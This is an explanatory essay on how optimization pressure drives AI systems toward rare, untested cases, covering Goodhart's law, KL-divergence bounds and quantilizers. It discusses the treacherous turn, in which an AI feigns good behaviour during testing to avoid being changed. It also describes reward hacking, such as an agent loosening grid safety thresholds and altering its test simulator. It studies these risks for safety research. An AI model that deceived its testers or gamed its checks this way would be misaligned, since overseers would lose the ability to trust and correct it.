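# Why optimization drives capable systems toward rare and untested situations

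## The claim and the terms it needs

AI safety researchers often argue that a system can behave well on every ordinary case its makers try and still fail in use, because optimization steers it toward cases that ordinary tests almost never include. Optimization here means any process that compares options and keeps the ones with the highest score. A chess program optimizes when it picks a move, and so does a spammer who rewrites a message until it gets past the filter. People trust most machines because they have done well in tests, and the argument bears on how much trust such results justify.

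The problem is older than modern AI and also occurs in ordinary office software. Companies that send automatic email, such as an airline telling a passenger about a delay, often don't want replies, so some used the made-up sender address donotreply@donotreply.com. An article on the security mindset at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI risk, quotes an account of how somebody registered the domain donotreply.com and began to receive everything sent there. This included bounced copies of misaddressed messages, some with bank account statements and some with site information about military bases in Iraq. A trial with ordinary customers would have shown no problem, because the notices would have arrived and the occasional reply would have disappeared. The senders knew that they did not own the domain, and presumably they thought the lost replies were harmless. Someone choosing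 a domain name for a shop would hardly ever pick that one, but someone looking for places where other people carelessly send their mail would pick it at once.

### Terms

A distribution is the set of possible cases and their probabilities. The base distribution is the distribution before any optimization, and its tail is the extreme, low-probability part that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. Samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system encounters and the cases it was trained or tested on.

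The true objective is what people want. A proxy is the measurable score that someone optimizes in its place, as when a company wants satisfied customers and bases bonuses on survey results. In AI, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or outputs.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects options for a high score. One measure is the number of candidates the process compares before choosing one. Another is the KL divergence from the base distribution, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome has become, averaged over the outcomes the optimized system now produces. For example, a process that discards the worst nine tenths of a system's outputs makes each remaining output ten times more likely, so the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

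### Two barrels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made versions of the argument for almost two decades. His *Magical Categories* (2008) responds to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines learn to recognize happiness in human faces and voices, and that engineers then hard-wire the result as the values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no statistical guarantee from past success to future success" unless the training problems and the real ones come from the same i.i.d. process. *Context disaster* states the argument more fully. It is one of the pages that he and others wrote for the website Arbital, in about 2015 to 2017 according to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*.

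Suppose a tester draws balls at random from barrel A. If 1,000 draws turn up no red ball, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three balls in a thousand are red, because any larger share would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. The calculation assumes that the draws are i.i.d., and it gives no figure for a ball drawn from a different barrel, B. If B resembles A, the draws from A are still evidence about B, but the strength of that evidence depends on how close the resemblance is, and counting balls from A does not show that.

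Taken alone, this argument proves too much, because every use of a machine differs from its tests in some respect, if only the date. Arbital gives the example that logic cannot guarantee the electron has the same mass after January 1, 2017 as before, though no sane person doubts it. Anyone who wants to distrust a test record therefore needs a substantive reason to think that use differs from testing in a way that matters. Yudkowsky asks how shocked people should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if an AI that behaved well during development behaves badly afterwards. Those who expect alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people want) to be difficult answer about 1, and the rest of the page tries to justify that answer.

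The page argues against what the philosopher John Danaher called the safety test objection, the view that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is friendly before anyone releases it. Yudkowsky sees several ways this could fail that have little to do with sampling. A careless project may skip the tests. The standard may be so strict that no AI anyone can build meets it, and somebody then lowers it. The test environment may leak, or the AI may alter its own workings after passing. The two-barrel argument covers the remaining case, in which the tests are honest and thorough and the system's decision process stays the same afterwards, but the results still don't hold after release.

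The substantive reason offered is optimization. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, stated the idea most compactly in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), using a small calculation on random numbers. A search goes through many options and takes the extreme ones, so outcomes that were very improbable under random choice become likely. On this view, Barrel B holds cases that some process picked for their scores.

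Distribution shift can happen without optimization. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) retells the loss of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that fell silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. No ground test had reproduced those eleven months, but no process was searching for the flaw either. The optimization argument adds a process that does search, so we can say that the shift will be toward whatever scores highest.

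### The argument in four premises

1. Options are many. The system, or whoever optimizes it or uses it, chooses among far more possibilities than any test can cover.
2. Selection favors extremes. Choosing by score picks options that are unusual under the base distribution, and the harder the selection, the more unusual they are.
3. Tests do not reach the extremes. The cases on which the system earned its good record came from the ordinary part of the distribution, or from a time when the extreme options were out of its reach.
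4. Behavior there can differ. Nothing about good behavior on the tested cases forces good behavior on the extreme ones.

If all four hold, a clean record on ordinary cases does not bound the rate of failure in use.

The first premise, that the set of possibilities is large, is the easiest to grant. Yudkowsky calculates that there are 2^65,536 black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile". Any practical list of examples covers only a tiny fraction of such a set. But a large set of possibilities matters only if something can search it. A thermostat with two settings has neither a large set of possibilities nor the ability to search one.

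Garrabrant argues that the second premise applies even without an adversary, because any optimization distorts small probabilities. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* adds that on many classes of problems the best solution lies at an extreme edge of the space of solutions, where it may look to people like a very unnatural instance of what they asked for. The LessWrong article gives the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, who suggested at a conference that a drive to improve the compression of sensory data would lead an AI to do science and make art. Both do help with compression, but the AI would score far higher by setting up devices that emit encrypted streams of zeros, which look like noise, and then revealing the key, so that an enormous amount of data can be compressed to almost nothing. How close a real optimizer gets to such an extreme solution depends on how hard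 it searches, so the premise is a matter of degree.

Simple arithmetic supports the third premise. About nine times in ten, a test of 1,000 ordinary cases will miss a fault that affects one case in 10,000. Other extreme cases are missing from tests because the system could not yet act on them when it was tested. Testers who also search for bad cases can find some of the rare and extreme ones, so the premise is weaker for deliberate attempts to break a system than for sampling.

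The usual illustration of the fourth premise is a story about tanks, which Yudkowsky tells with the warning that he never found its source and that it may not be true. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, then test it on 100 held-out photos, and it gets all of them right. The Pentagon tries it, and it does no better than chance. The tank photos were taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Even if the story is false, it illustrates the mechanism. The rules "tank" and "cloudy" gave the same answer on every photo that anyone had checked, so checking more photos of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

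The fourth premise uses the word "can", and much of the disagreement is over that word. A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that the real dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems transfers to stronger ones, and that comparisons with space probes can't settle the amount. That seems right. The four premises remove a guarantee and give a reason to expect trouble in a particular region, but they don't establish a probability of failure. Estimating that probability requires knowing how strong the selection is and how the system behaves away from its tested cases.

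### Where the pressure comes from

One source of pressure toward rare situations is the system's own search. A planner that considers thousands of action sequences and carries out the best one brings about situations that a random sequence would almost never produce. The article that tells the donotreply story compares the designer's difficulty to that of a cryptographer facing an intelligent attacker. The search exploits whatever flaws the design leaves, though nobody intends any harm.

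Training also applies optimization pressure. It repeatedly adjusts a system in whatever direction raises its score, so it works as a search over policies. This search keeps a policy that earns a high score in an unintended way as readily as one that earns it as intended. The pressure acts before anyone uses the system, and the trained system may do no searching of its own.

Users and opponents put pressure on a system from outside, as the buyer of donotreply.com did. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) gives Google Search as an example. As its writer understands the history, for a while the main changes to the product were meant to make it harder for people to game PageRank, the formula that ranks web pages by the links that point to them. In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned how far the comparison with security holds. He suggested that perhaps no optimizer will be vastly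 stronger than the people around it, because people's abilities will grow along with those of the machines. He still thought designers would need very low failure rates, since a chance fault might produce a powerful adversary, but he would aim to keep such an adversary from arising at all.

A system's actions can also change the data it meets next, even when it isn't selecting extremes. This is called self-induced distribution shift. For example, a navigation app that sends every driver down a quiet street makes the street busy, so its record of quiet streets becomes out of date. As with selection of extremes, the system's earlier data no longer represents the situations it faces.

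### Three classes of problem, and the place of deception

Arbital sorts the foreseeable failures into three classes. The class closest to the four premises bears the name "more options, more problems". Yudkowsky writes V for the true objective, U for whatever the system in fact maximizes, and Π for the set of policies that the system can work out and follow. He sets V at zero for the outcome in which nobody runs the system. While the system is weak its set of policies is a small one, Π₁, and later it is a larger one, Π₂. The trouble consists of two facts about the same U:

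- the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U has an expected V above zero;
- the policy in Π₂ with the highest expected U has an expected V below zero.

His illustration is based on Hibbard's proposal. An AI that maximizes smiles but has few options gets them by doing its work well, which pleases people. With the same goal but more options, it can get more smiles by administering heroin, and eventually by covering everything within reach with microscopic smiling faces.

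A second class, "revving into the red", covers failures that appear when a system uses more computing power, without new options and without any intent to mislead. In one of the page's examples, an AI weighs theories of the universe by their simplicity. At first it considers only ordinary theories and acts sensibly. With more computing power, it also considers theories in which the universe is unimaginably larger. The size of these universes grows much faster than the probability of the theories shrinks, so tiny chances of gigantic effects come to determine what the AI does.

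The remaining class is the treacherous turn, a phrase from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. During testing, the system already expects its policy to end badly by the programmers' standards, and it behaves well because it has worked out that they would otherwise change it. In the notation above, the programmers' early estimate of V is positive while the system's is negative. In "more options, more problems", both early estimates are positive and sincerely held.

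This is the deceptive case, and the claim about optimization does not depend on it. The difference matters for testing. Yudkowsky compares testing for deception to checking whether a man is a con artist by asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, when he could steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. An honest man and a thief would both hand over the bills, so the test provides almost no evidence. Danaher objected that, on this view, no amount of empirical evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky accepts this for evidence from short-term outward behavior, but looks for other kinds, such as records of the AI's thinking that begin before it has learned to hide anything.

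Testing is more likely to work when optimization is the only cause of the problem. A system with no model of its testers won't try to hide its behavior from them, so a trial that offered it the wider set of options would reveal the bad choice. The difficulty is building that trial before the options are real. Even then, seeing the failure may not be enough. In the page's fable, the AI first goes wrong when it discovers that tickling people makes them smile. The programmers notice and stop the tickling, but the preference for smiles that led to it remains.

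## How choosing the best of many options makes rare cases common

Garrabrant's calculation in *Optimization Amplifies* uses a long list of random numbers. Suppose the list holds a million independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 with probability about 0.003 percent. (Garrabrant gives 0.006 percent, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from zero in either direction.) Picking a number at random will almost never give one above 4. But the list contains about 32 such numbers on average, and picking the largest gives one unless the list has none, which happens about twice in a hundred trillion lists.

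The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about 3 percent of the time, and the chance reaches 50 percent at about 22,000 draws. The largest value grows slowly with the number of draws. It is typically about 3.2 for a thousand draws, 4.8 for a million and 6.1 for a billion. Its rarity grows much faster, since the best of a million draws is roughly a one-in-a-million draw whatever the distribution. A slightly higher score can therefore mean a much rarer item, and someone who watches only the score may not notice the change.

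Garrabrant's other example is about small changes in the target. The numbers are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chooser takes the one farthest from .499. The best possible choice is 1, which is .501 away, but 0 is almost as good at .499 away. With ten numbers, the winner is usually near one end or the other, and it is above the target 51 percent of the time. If the target moves to .501, that figure becomes 49 percent, a difference too small to detect from a few dozen results. With 1,000 numbers, the figures are 93 percent and 7 percent. With a million, the winner is practically always next to 1 for the first target and next to 0 for the second.

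With the target at .499, the lower end can win only if no draw lands above .998. Ten draws will usually all miss that range, but a million almost never will. Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization requires a mathematician's precision even from people who only want a roughly right result. But by the chooser's own measure, 0 scores only .002 worse than 1, so which end wins matters only if the ends differ in some way the measure leaves out.

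Neither effect requires random draws. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as anything that takes a base distribution, a score and an amount of power k, and returns a new distribution. At zero power the distribution is unchanged. As power rises, the average score never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on states with scores near the maximum. Their example of a gradual optimizer multiplies each state's base probability by e^(k × score), then rescales so that the total is 1.

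They also describe a railway junction where an AI sets two switches. It scores the setting that sends both trains straight on at 0.9 and the two settings that divert one train at 0.7 and 0.4. It mistakenly gives the highest score, 1.0, to the setting that makes the trains collide. If the four settings start out equally likely and the gradual optimizer works on these scores, the probability of a collision is 25 percent at k = 0, 31 percent at k = 1, 70 percent at k = 10 and more than 99.99 percent at k = 100. Even with the scoring error, a weak optimizer would avoid the collision most of the time.

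### Corners

When options have many variables, the highest-scoring option often has every variable at one of its limits. For example, a score might be a weighted sum of fifty variables, each between 0 and 1. Raising a variable with a positive weight always increases the score, and so does lowering one with a negative weight, so the best option sets every variable to 0 or 1. The probability that a uniformly random point is within 0.1 of that option in every variable is 0.1^50, or 10^-50.

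If all the weights equal 1, the corner scores 50, a typical random point scores about 25, and the best of a million random points scores about 35. So none of a million random trials lands near the optimum, but a search that adjusts one variable at a time gets there in fifty steps.

This is a simple case of edge instantiation. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how edge instantiation surprises designers. As in "more options, more problems", there is a smaller and a larger set of options, but here the smaller set holds the policies the programmer thought of and the larger set holds those the system will consider. Arbital suggests that people don't think of the strange plan because they look for normal plans that they would like.

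Forbidding the strange option often helps less than expected. Suppose the designers of the fifty-variable system rule out every point where all the variables are within 0.1 of their corner values. The best remaining option, in the limit, sets one variable to 0.9 and leaves the other forty-nine at 1, for a score of 49.9, compared with 50 at the corner. Arbital calls this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy".

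Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a broader claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment for the website Edge.org. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas.

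Trade-offs give an optimizer a reason to push variables that its score leaves out. Most things people care about use up time, money, space or material, and the optimizer can take these from whatever the score omits to improve what it includes. Without a trade-off, a fifty-first variable with weight zero could take any value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but a robot's score rises with only some of them and omits the others. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute leaves less room for the rest, and each attribute has a minimum value. Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and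 using the freed resources to raise one that counts, so the state would not be final.

In the paper's example, a platform that recommends content has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value to people is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score that the system maximizes. If every attribute can fall to zero, the highest score comes from setting revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total value of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give a total of 20. In the paper's run, which starts with high diversity and well-being, total value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point.

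Whether it is bad for an ignored attribute to reach its floor depends on how low the floor is and how much people mind. The paper's second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can exceed any limit if the floor is low enough. Roughly, this happens when no amount of one attribute can make up for unlimited loss of another.

The LessWrong post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's remark holds when the target is an ordinary value. An AI told to make as many widgets as possible benefits from dominating the world's widget industry. An AI told to make 100 a day could apparently just run the factory well. But suppose that its score is minus the squared difference between output and 100. The expected score is then

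−(average output − 100)² − (variance of output).

Good management brings the first term to zero, which leaves only the variance to improve. Random events such as late deliveries keep the variance above zero, but the policy with the highest expected score makes it as small as possible by building spare capacity, taking control of suppliers and, in the worst case, removing people who might interfere. The average output looks normal, but it varies unusually little.

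If the score over the fifty variables instead peaks where every variable equals 0.5, the optimum is the center of the space, and no single variable has a strange value. Even so, a random point has a probability of only about 10^-35 of lying within 0.1 of the center in every variable. Such a point may not seem strange to anyone or do any harm, and Russell's "often" seems the right word.

### How far selection can raise a probability

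The optimizer in these examples finds the best option, but most real optimizers stop short of it. Simple bounds limit how common a given amount of optimization can make a rare event.

The easiest case is best-of-n. Let p be the event's base probability. The chosen candidate can belong to the event only if at least one of the n candidates does, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which never exceeds np. So best-of-n multiplies the probability of any event by at most n, whatever the score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each output y when no two outputs have the same score. It is

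F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the base probability of scoring no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is that of scoring strictly lower. The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is y's own base probability, and factoring the difference of powers gives the same limit of n.

When there are very many outputs and each is improbable, the density ratio takes the form n·u^(n−1), where u is the output's rank under the base distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses this form. With n = 10, the very best outputs become ten times more likely, and an output of median quality becomes about fifty times less likely.

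Since no outcome's density ratio exceeds n, the average of its logarithm, which is the KL divergence, cannot exceed ln n. The true maximum is slightly lower, at ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and 12.8 for a million. Researchers had often treated this expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if there are only two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, drawing more candidates can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

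The effect of selection multiplies across steps, so a system that takes the best of ten options at each of six successive steps can make a particular sequence up to a million times more likely.

Developers who optimize AI systems often limit the KL divergence itself, without fixing a number of candidates. Suppose that it is at most K, and let a be the event's probability after optimization. Sorting all outcomes into two groups, those where the event happens and those where it doesn't, can only lower the divergence, so

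a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The parts of the left side that contain only a add up to no less than −ln 2, and the part with ln(1 − p) adds something positive or zero. What remains is a ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ K, which gives

a ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

Probability theorists call this kind of result the entropy inequality. *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (Sethuraman, 2026), a set of lectures on systems of many interacting particles, gives a slightly tighter form with ln(1 + 1/p) in the denominator.

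The ceiling depends on the event's probability only through its logarithm, so making an event a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the ceiling by only a third. For a one-in-a-million event, the formula gives a ceiling of 12.3 percent at 1 nat and 77.4 percent at 10 nats. Solving the inequality before simplifying it gives the exact ceilings, 9.5 and 76 percent.

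A limit on the density ratio of each outcome works very differently. The table compares the two kinds of limit for an event with a base probability of one in a million.

| Limit K, in nats | Highest probability if every log density ratio is at most K | Highest probability if only the average (the KL divergence) is at most K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
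| 5 | 148 in a million | 41% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 76% |

A limit on average divergence from the base system is weak because the average weights each outcome by how often the optimized system produces it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the divergence needed to produce an event of base probability p a small fraction α of the time as α ln(α/p). Raising a one-in-a-million event to 1 percent makes it ten thousand times more likely but takes only about 0.09 nats, because the system behaves as before the other 99 percent of the time. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples can raise the same event to at most 0.1 percent, while another policy with the same 5.9 nats of divergence can raise it to about 48 percent.

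Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result for scores with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For such a score, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from the base is arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, so that its average is 2. The base produces a score above a million once in 10^12 draws. A policy that does so once in 100,000 draws has an average of about 22, and its divergence from the base is less than 0.0002 nats. This can't happen when the tails are light. If the score follows a standard normal distribution, for example, a divergence of 0.0002 nats can raise its average by at most 0.02.

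There is still a real case for KL limits. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a limit on KL divergence keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they were unlikely to begin with. They point out that some alternatives are much worse, such as a limit on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. A total variation limit of 0.1 allows an impossible event to become 10 percent likely, which any KL limit would rule out because the KL divergence of that change is infinite.

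But the table suggests that "very unlikely" needs a number. One in a million isn't rare enough for a limit of a few nats to offer much protection. The total divergence also matters more than the divergence per step. Cohen and colleagues note that when a model writes one piece at a time, the divergence over the whole output is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A tenth of a nat per word therefore comes to 10 nats after a hundred words.

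The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and which Cross and colleagues recommend considering, limits the density ratio directly. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No outcome can become more than 1/q times as likely, so an outcome with probability p in tests has probability at most p/q in use. With q at 1 percent, the one-in-a-million event stays at or below one in ten thousand. The quantilizer's choices score lower, however. In Garrabrant's example, a random pick from the top 1 percent averages about 2.7, while the largest of a million averages about 4.8.

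All these figures are upper limits, and an optimizer reaches them only if the score favors the event. In Garrabrant's example, numbers above 4 become common because the score is the number itself. An event unrelated to the score stays as likely as before, however many options the optimizer chooses from. For example, if one in ten numbers were colored blue at random, the largest of a million would still be blue one time in ten. Events that score badly become rarer, which is the purpose of optimizing.

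A policy that can diverge from its base model by only a limited number of nats does best to make the changes that raise its score most per nat. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that a reward model would score as highly as possible. The best string they found had a probability of about e^-1340 under the base model. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026, far less than the same divergence could gain by favoring the base model's better answers. Even if the string were rewarded heavily enough to be worth producing, a limit of 10 nats would keep its probability below 1 percent.

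## Why the chosen option is often one the measure gets wrong

Selection makes rare cases common, but that alone is not enough reason to expect harm. A search can find an option that is both very unusual and very good, such as a winning chess move that no human player would have considered. The problem comes from the difference between the score and the true objective. An option can score highly because it is good or because the score overrates it, and choosing the highest score favors both kinds of option.

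### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a manager compares 100 projects that are all worth exactly the same. Each estimate of a project's worth has a random, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 estimates is on average about 2.5 above the projects' real worth. The manager picks that project expecting to gain about 2.5 over an average one, but gains nothing because the projects are all worth the same. The bias comes entirely from picking the highest estimate, since each estimate is unbiased on its own. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

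If the projects' true values also vary, with the same standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 3.5 above the mean. When values and errors both follow normal distributions, the fraction of that gain that is real, on average, is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates, which here is one half. The chosen project is therefore about 1.8 better than a typical one, on average, while a manager who knew the true values could have chosen one 2.5 better.

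Halving every estimate removes the disappointment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for AI agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this kind of error the easiest to beat and recommends "just use Bayes!" Bayes' rule gives the expected true value for each estimate. If all the estimates are equally reliable, though, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the manager picks the same project but expects less of it.

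The correction matters more when some estimates are worse than others. Suppose 50 of the projects are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and the other 50 are new, with errors of standard deviation 2. The highest raw estimate almost always belongs to a new project, and that project's true value averages about 1.0. The true value of the familiar project with the highest estimate averages about 2.0. People usually have the least data about things that rarely happen, so choosing by raw score tends to favor the options whose scores are least accurate.

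### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now call almost any case in which optimizing a measure spoils it Goodhart's law. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* separated four ways this can happen, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

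In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the true objective plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value favors both. The optimizer's curse is an example. Garrabrant's example is that height helps in basketball, but the best player of the day was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided". That is compatible with the advice to use Bayes' rule, which corrects the manager's expectations but can't recover the difference between 1.8 and 2.5.

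In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and objective changes at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The first is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to data whose curvature is too small to notice. Selection then moves to a region where the curvature dominates. The second is a real change in how things work. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is correct at low altitude fails higher up.

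The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the proxy instead of only selecting by it. A person who notices that tall people are good at basketball won't grow by practicing, and a builder who puts up enough windmills changes the wind that the site survey measured. In the adversarial variant, other people learn which proxy is in use and exploit it, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

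*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition that includes it is very broad. The objection is fair, because noise alone never makes the relationship between proxy and objective collapse. In that case, *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy value. This is sound when the errors are normal and equally large for every option, but the manager with 50 new projects would have lost half the possible gain by following it.

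Garrabrant gives an abstract example in which the relationship does fail. The proxy U and the true objective V follow a joint normal distribution, except that no point can lie more than a fixed distance from the center. Suppose their correlation is 0.8 and the limit is 5 standard deviations. If we choose the highest U from a few thousand draws, V averages a little under 2.7, which is about the highest average that any number of draws gives. With more draws, the chosen point lies close to the limit, where a higher U is possible only with a lower V. After some thirty trillion draws, U is about 4.9 and V is below 1. An ordinary sample would show the correlation of 0.8 but not this decline in V.

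### Why the tails of the error matter

Under strong selection, the true value of the chosen option depends on how often very large errors occur. In the table, true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The errors are either normal with the same standard deviation, or heavy-tailed, exceeding x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. The scores are averages for normal errors and medians for heavy-tailed ones.

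| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's average true value, normal errors | Winner's score, heavy-tailed errors | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 120 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,200 | 0.003 |

When a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, the option with the highest score is usually an ordinary one with a huge error, because one enormous error is much more likely than a large error combined with a large true value. Someone who saw only the scores would think that this measure was finding far better options than one with normally distributed errors. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, a score of 7 is about 200,000 times as likely to come from a true value of 3.5 and an error of 3.5 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 7.

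Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for a chooser who accepts any option scoring above a threshold and then raises the threshold. Both versions assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

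When errors are independent of true value, selection never does worse on average than picking at random, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of scoring above the threshold. The gain over random may still disappear. Selection can do worse than random only if large errors go together with low true value, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the robot raises its score with resources taken from things that people care about.

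Even when errors are light-tailed, stricter selection can stop finding better options if the errors depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The measure is exact except for options with true values between −1 and 1, which have normal errors with standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every true value. An option outside that band scores above 8 only if its true value is above 8, which happens less than once in 10^15 draws. Options inside the band score above 8 about once in 27,000 draws, so they make up nearly all the options with such scores. As the bar rises, the average true value of the options above it should level off at 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better options within the band need smaller errors to clear the bar.

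Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two reward models, which are trained on human judgments to score text. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model and, with the larger one, 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores for the written texts looked approximately normal. One result for the random sequences was ambiguous, though the researchers still thought it consistent with light tails. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the errors may still depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they do, since other researchers have found that quality falls when training pushes a reward model's score too far.

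Developers can make the tails light by capping the score. This is harmless if extreme scores were never meaningful. But capping a trading program's rewards would give a large loss and a ruinous one the same score, so the cap would itself be an error in the objective.

### How much a safe objective has to specify

The favorable results assume that the measure scores every option separately, however strange the option is. Together, these scores carry a lot of information. In the table's normal case, each score carries half a bit of information about its option's true value, so the scores of a million options carry half a million bits. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information an objective needs for a very capable system to pursue it safely.

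In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy that scores every possible outcome, where an outcome is the full record of future observations. The score depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it, which is what the title means by "consequentialist". The designer fixes the proxy without knowing the environment in which the agent will act. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

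A result counts as catastrophic if its expected true value is below a threshold that lies between two baselines. The first, the value of an uninformed policy, is the most an agent can achieve on average without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The second, the value of an uninformed objective, is what people get when a fully capable agent maximizes a score unrelated to their wishes. The paper takes this second value to be close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, because a world rearranged to suit an arbitrary score would probably contain little that people want.

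Theorem 1 states that a proxy which keeps the agent at or above the threshold must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true objective. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. One comes up heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a probability slightly above the value of an uninformed objective.

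For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and one outcome in a million is safe. D is then about 9 bits. If any particular outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. The factor of a billion arises because the agent almost certainly can't reach the outcome the proxy ranks highest. It goes down the ranking until it finds an outcome it can reach, and that one must be safe too. The designer therefore needs something like a contingency plan covering about a billion outcomes.

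Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. In one possible failure they describe, the agent is scored on outages and on simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds to reduce them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to list.

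The estimate of terabytes is open to question, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, however long its record. For D to reach terabytes, safe outcomes must be almost unimaginably rare. They may well be, because nearly all possible strings of future observations are noise. But a short rule could exclude the noise if it applied to many outcomes at once. Theorem 1 rules out such rules by assuming that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning one outcome is bad gives no information about its neighbors.

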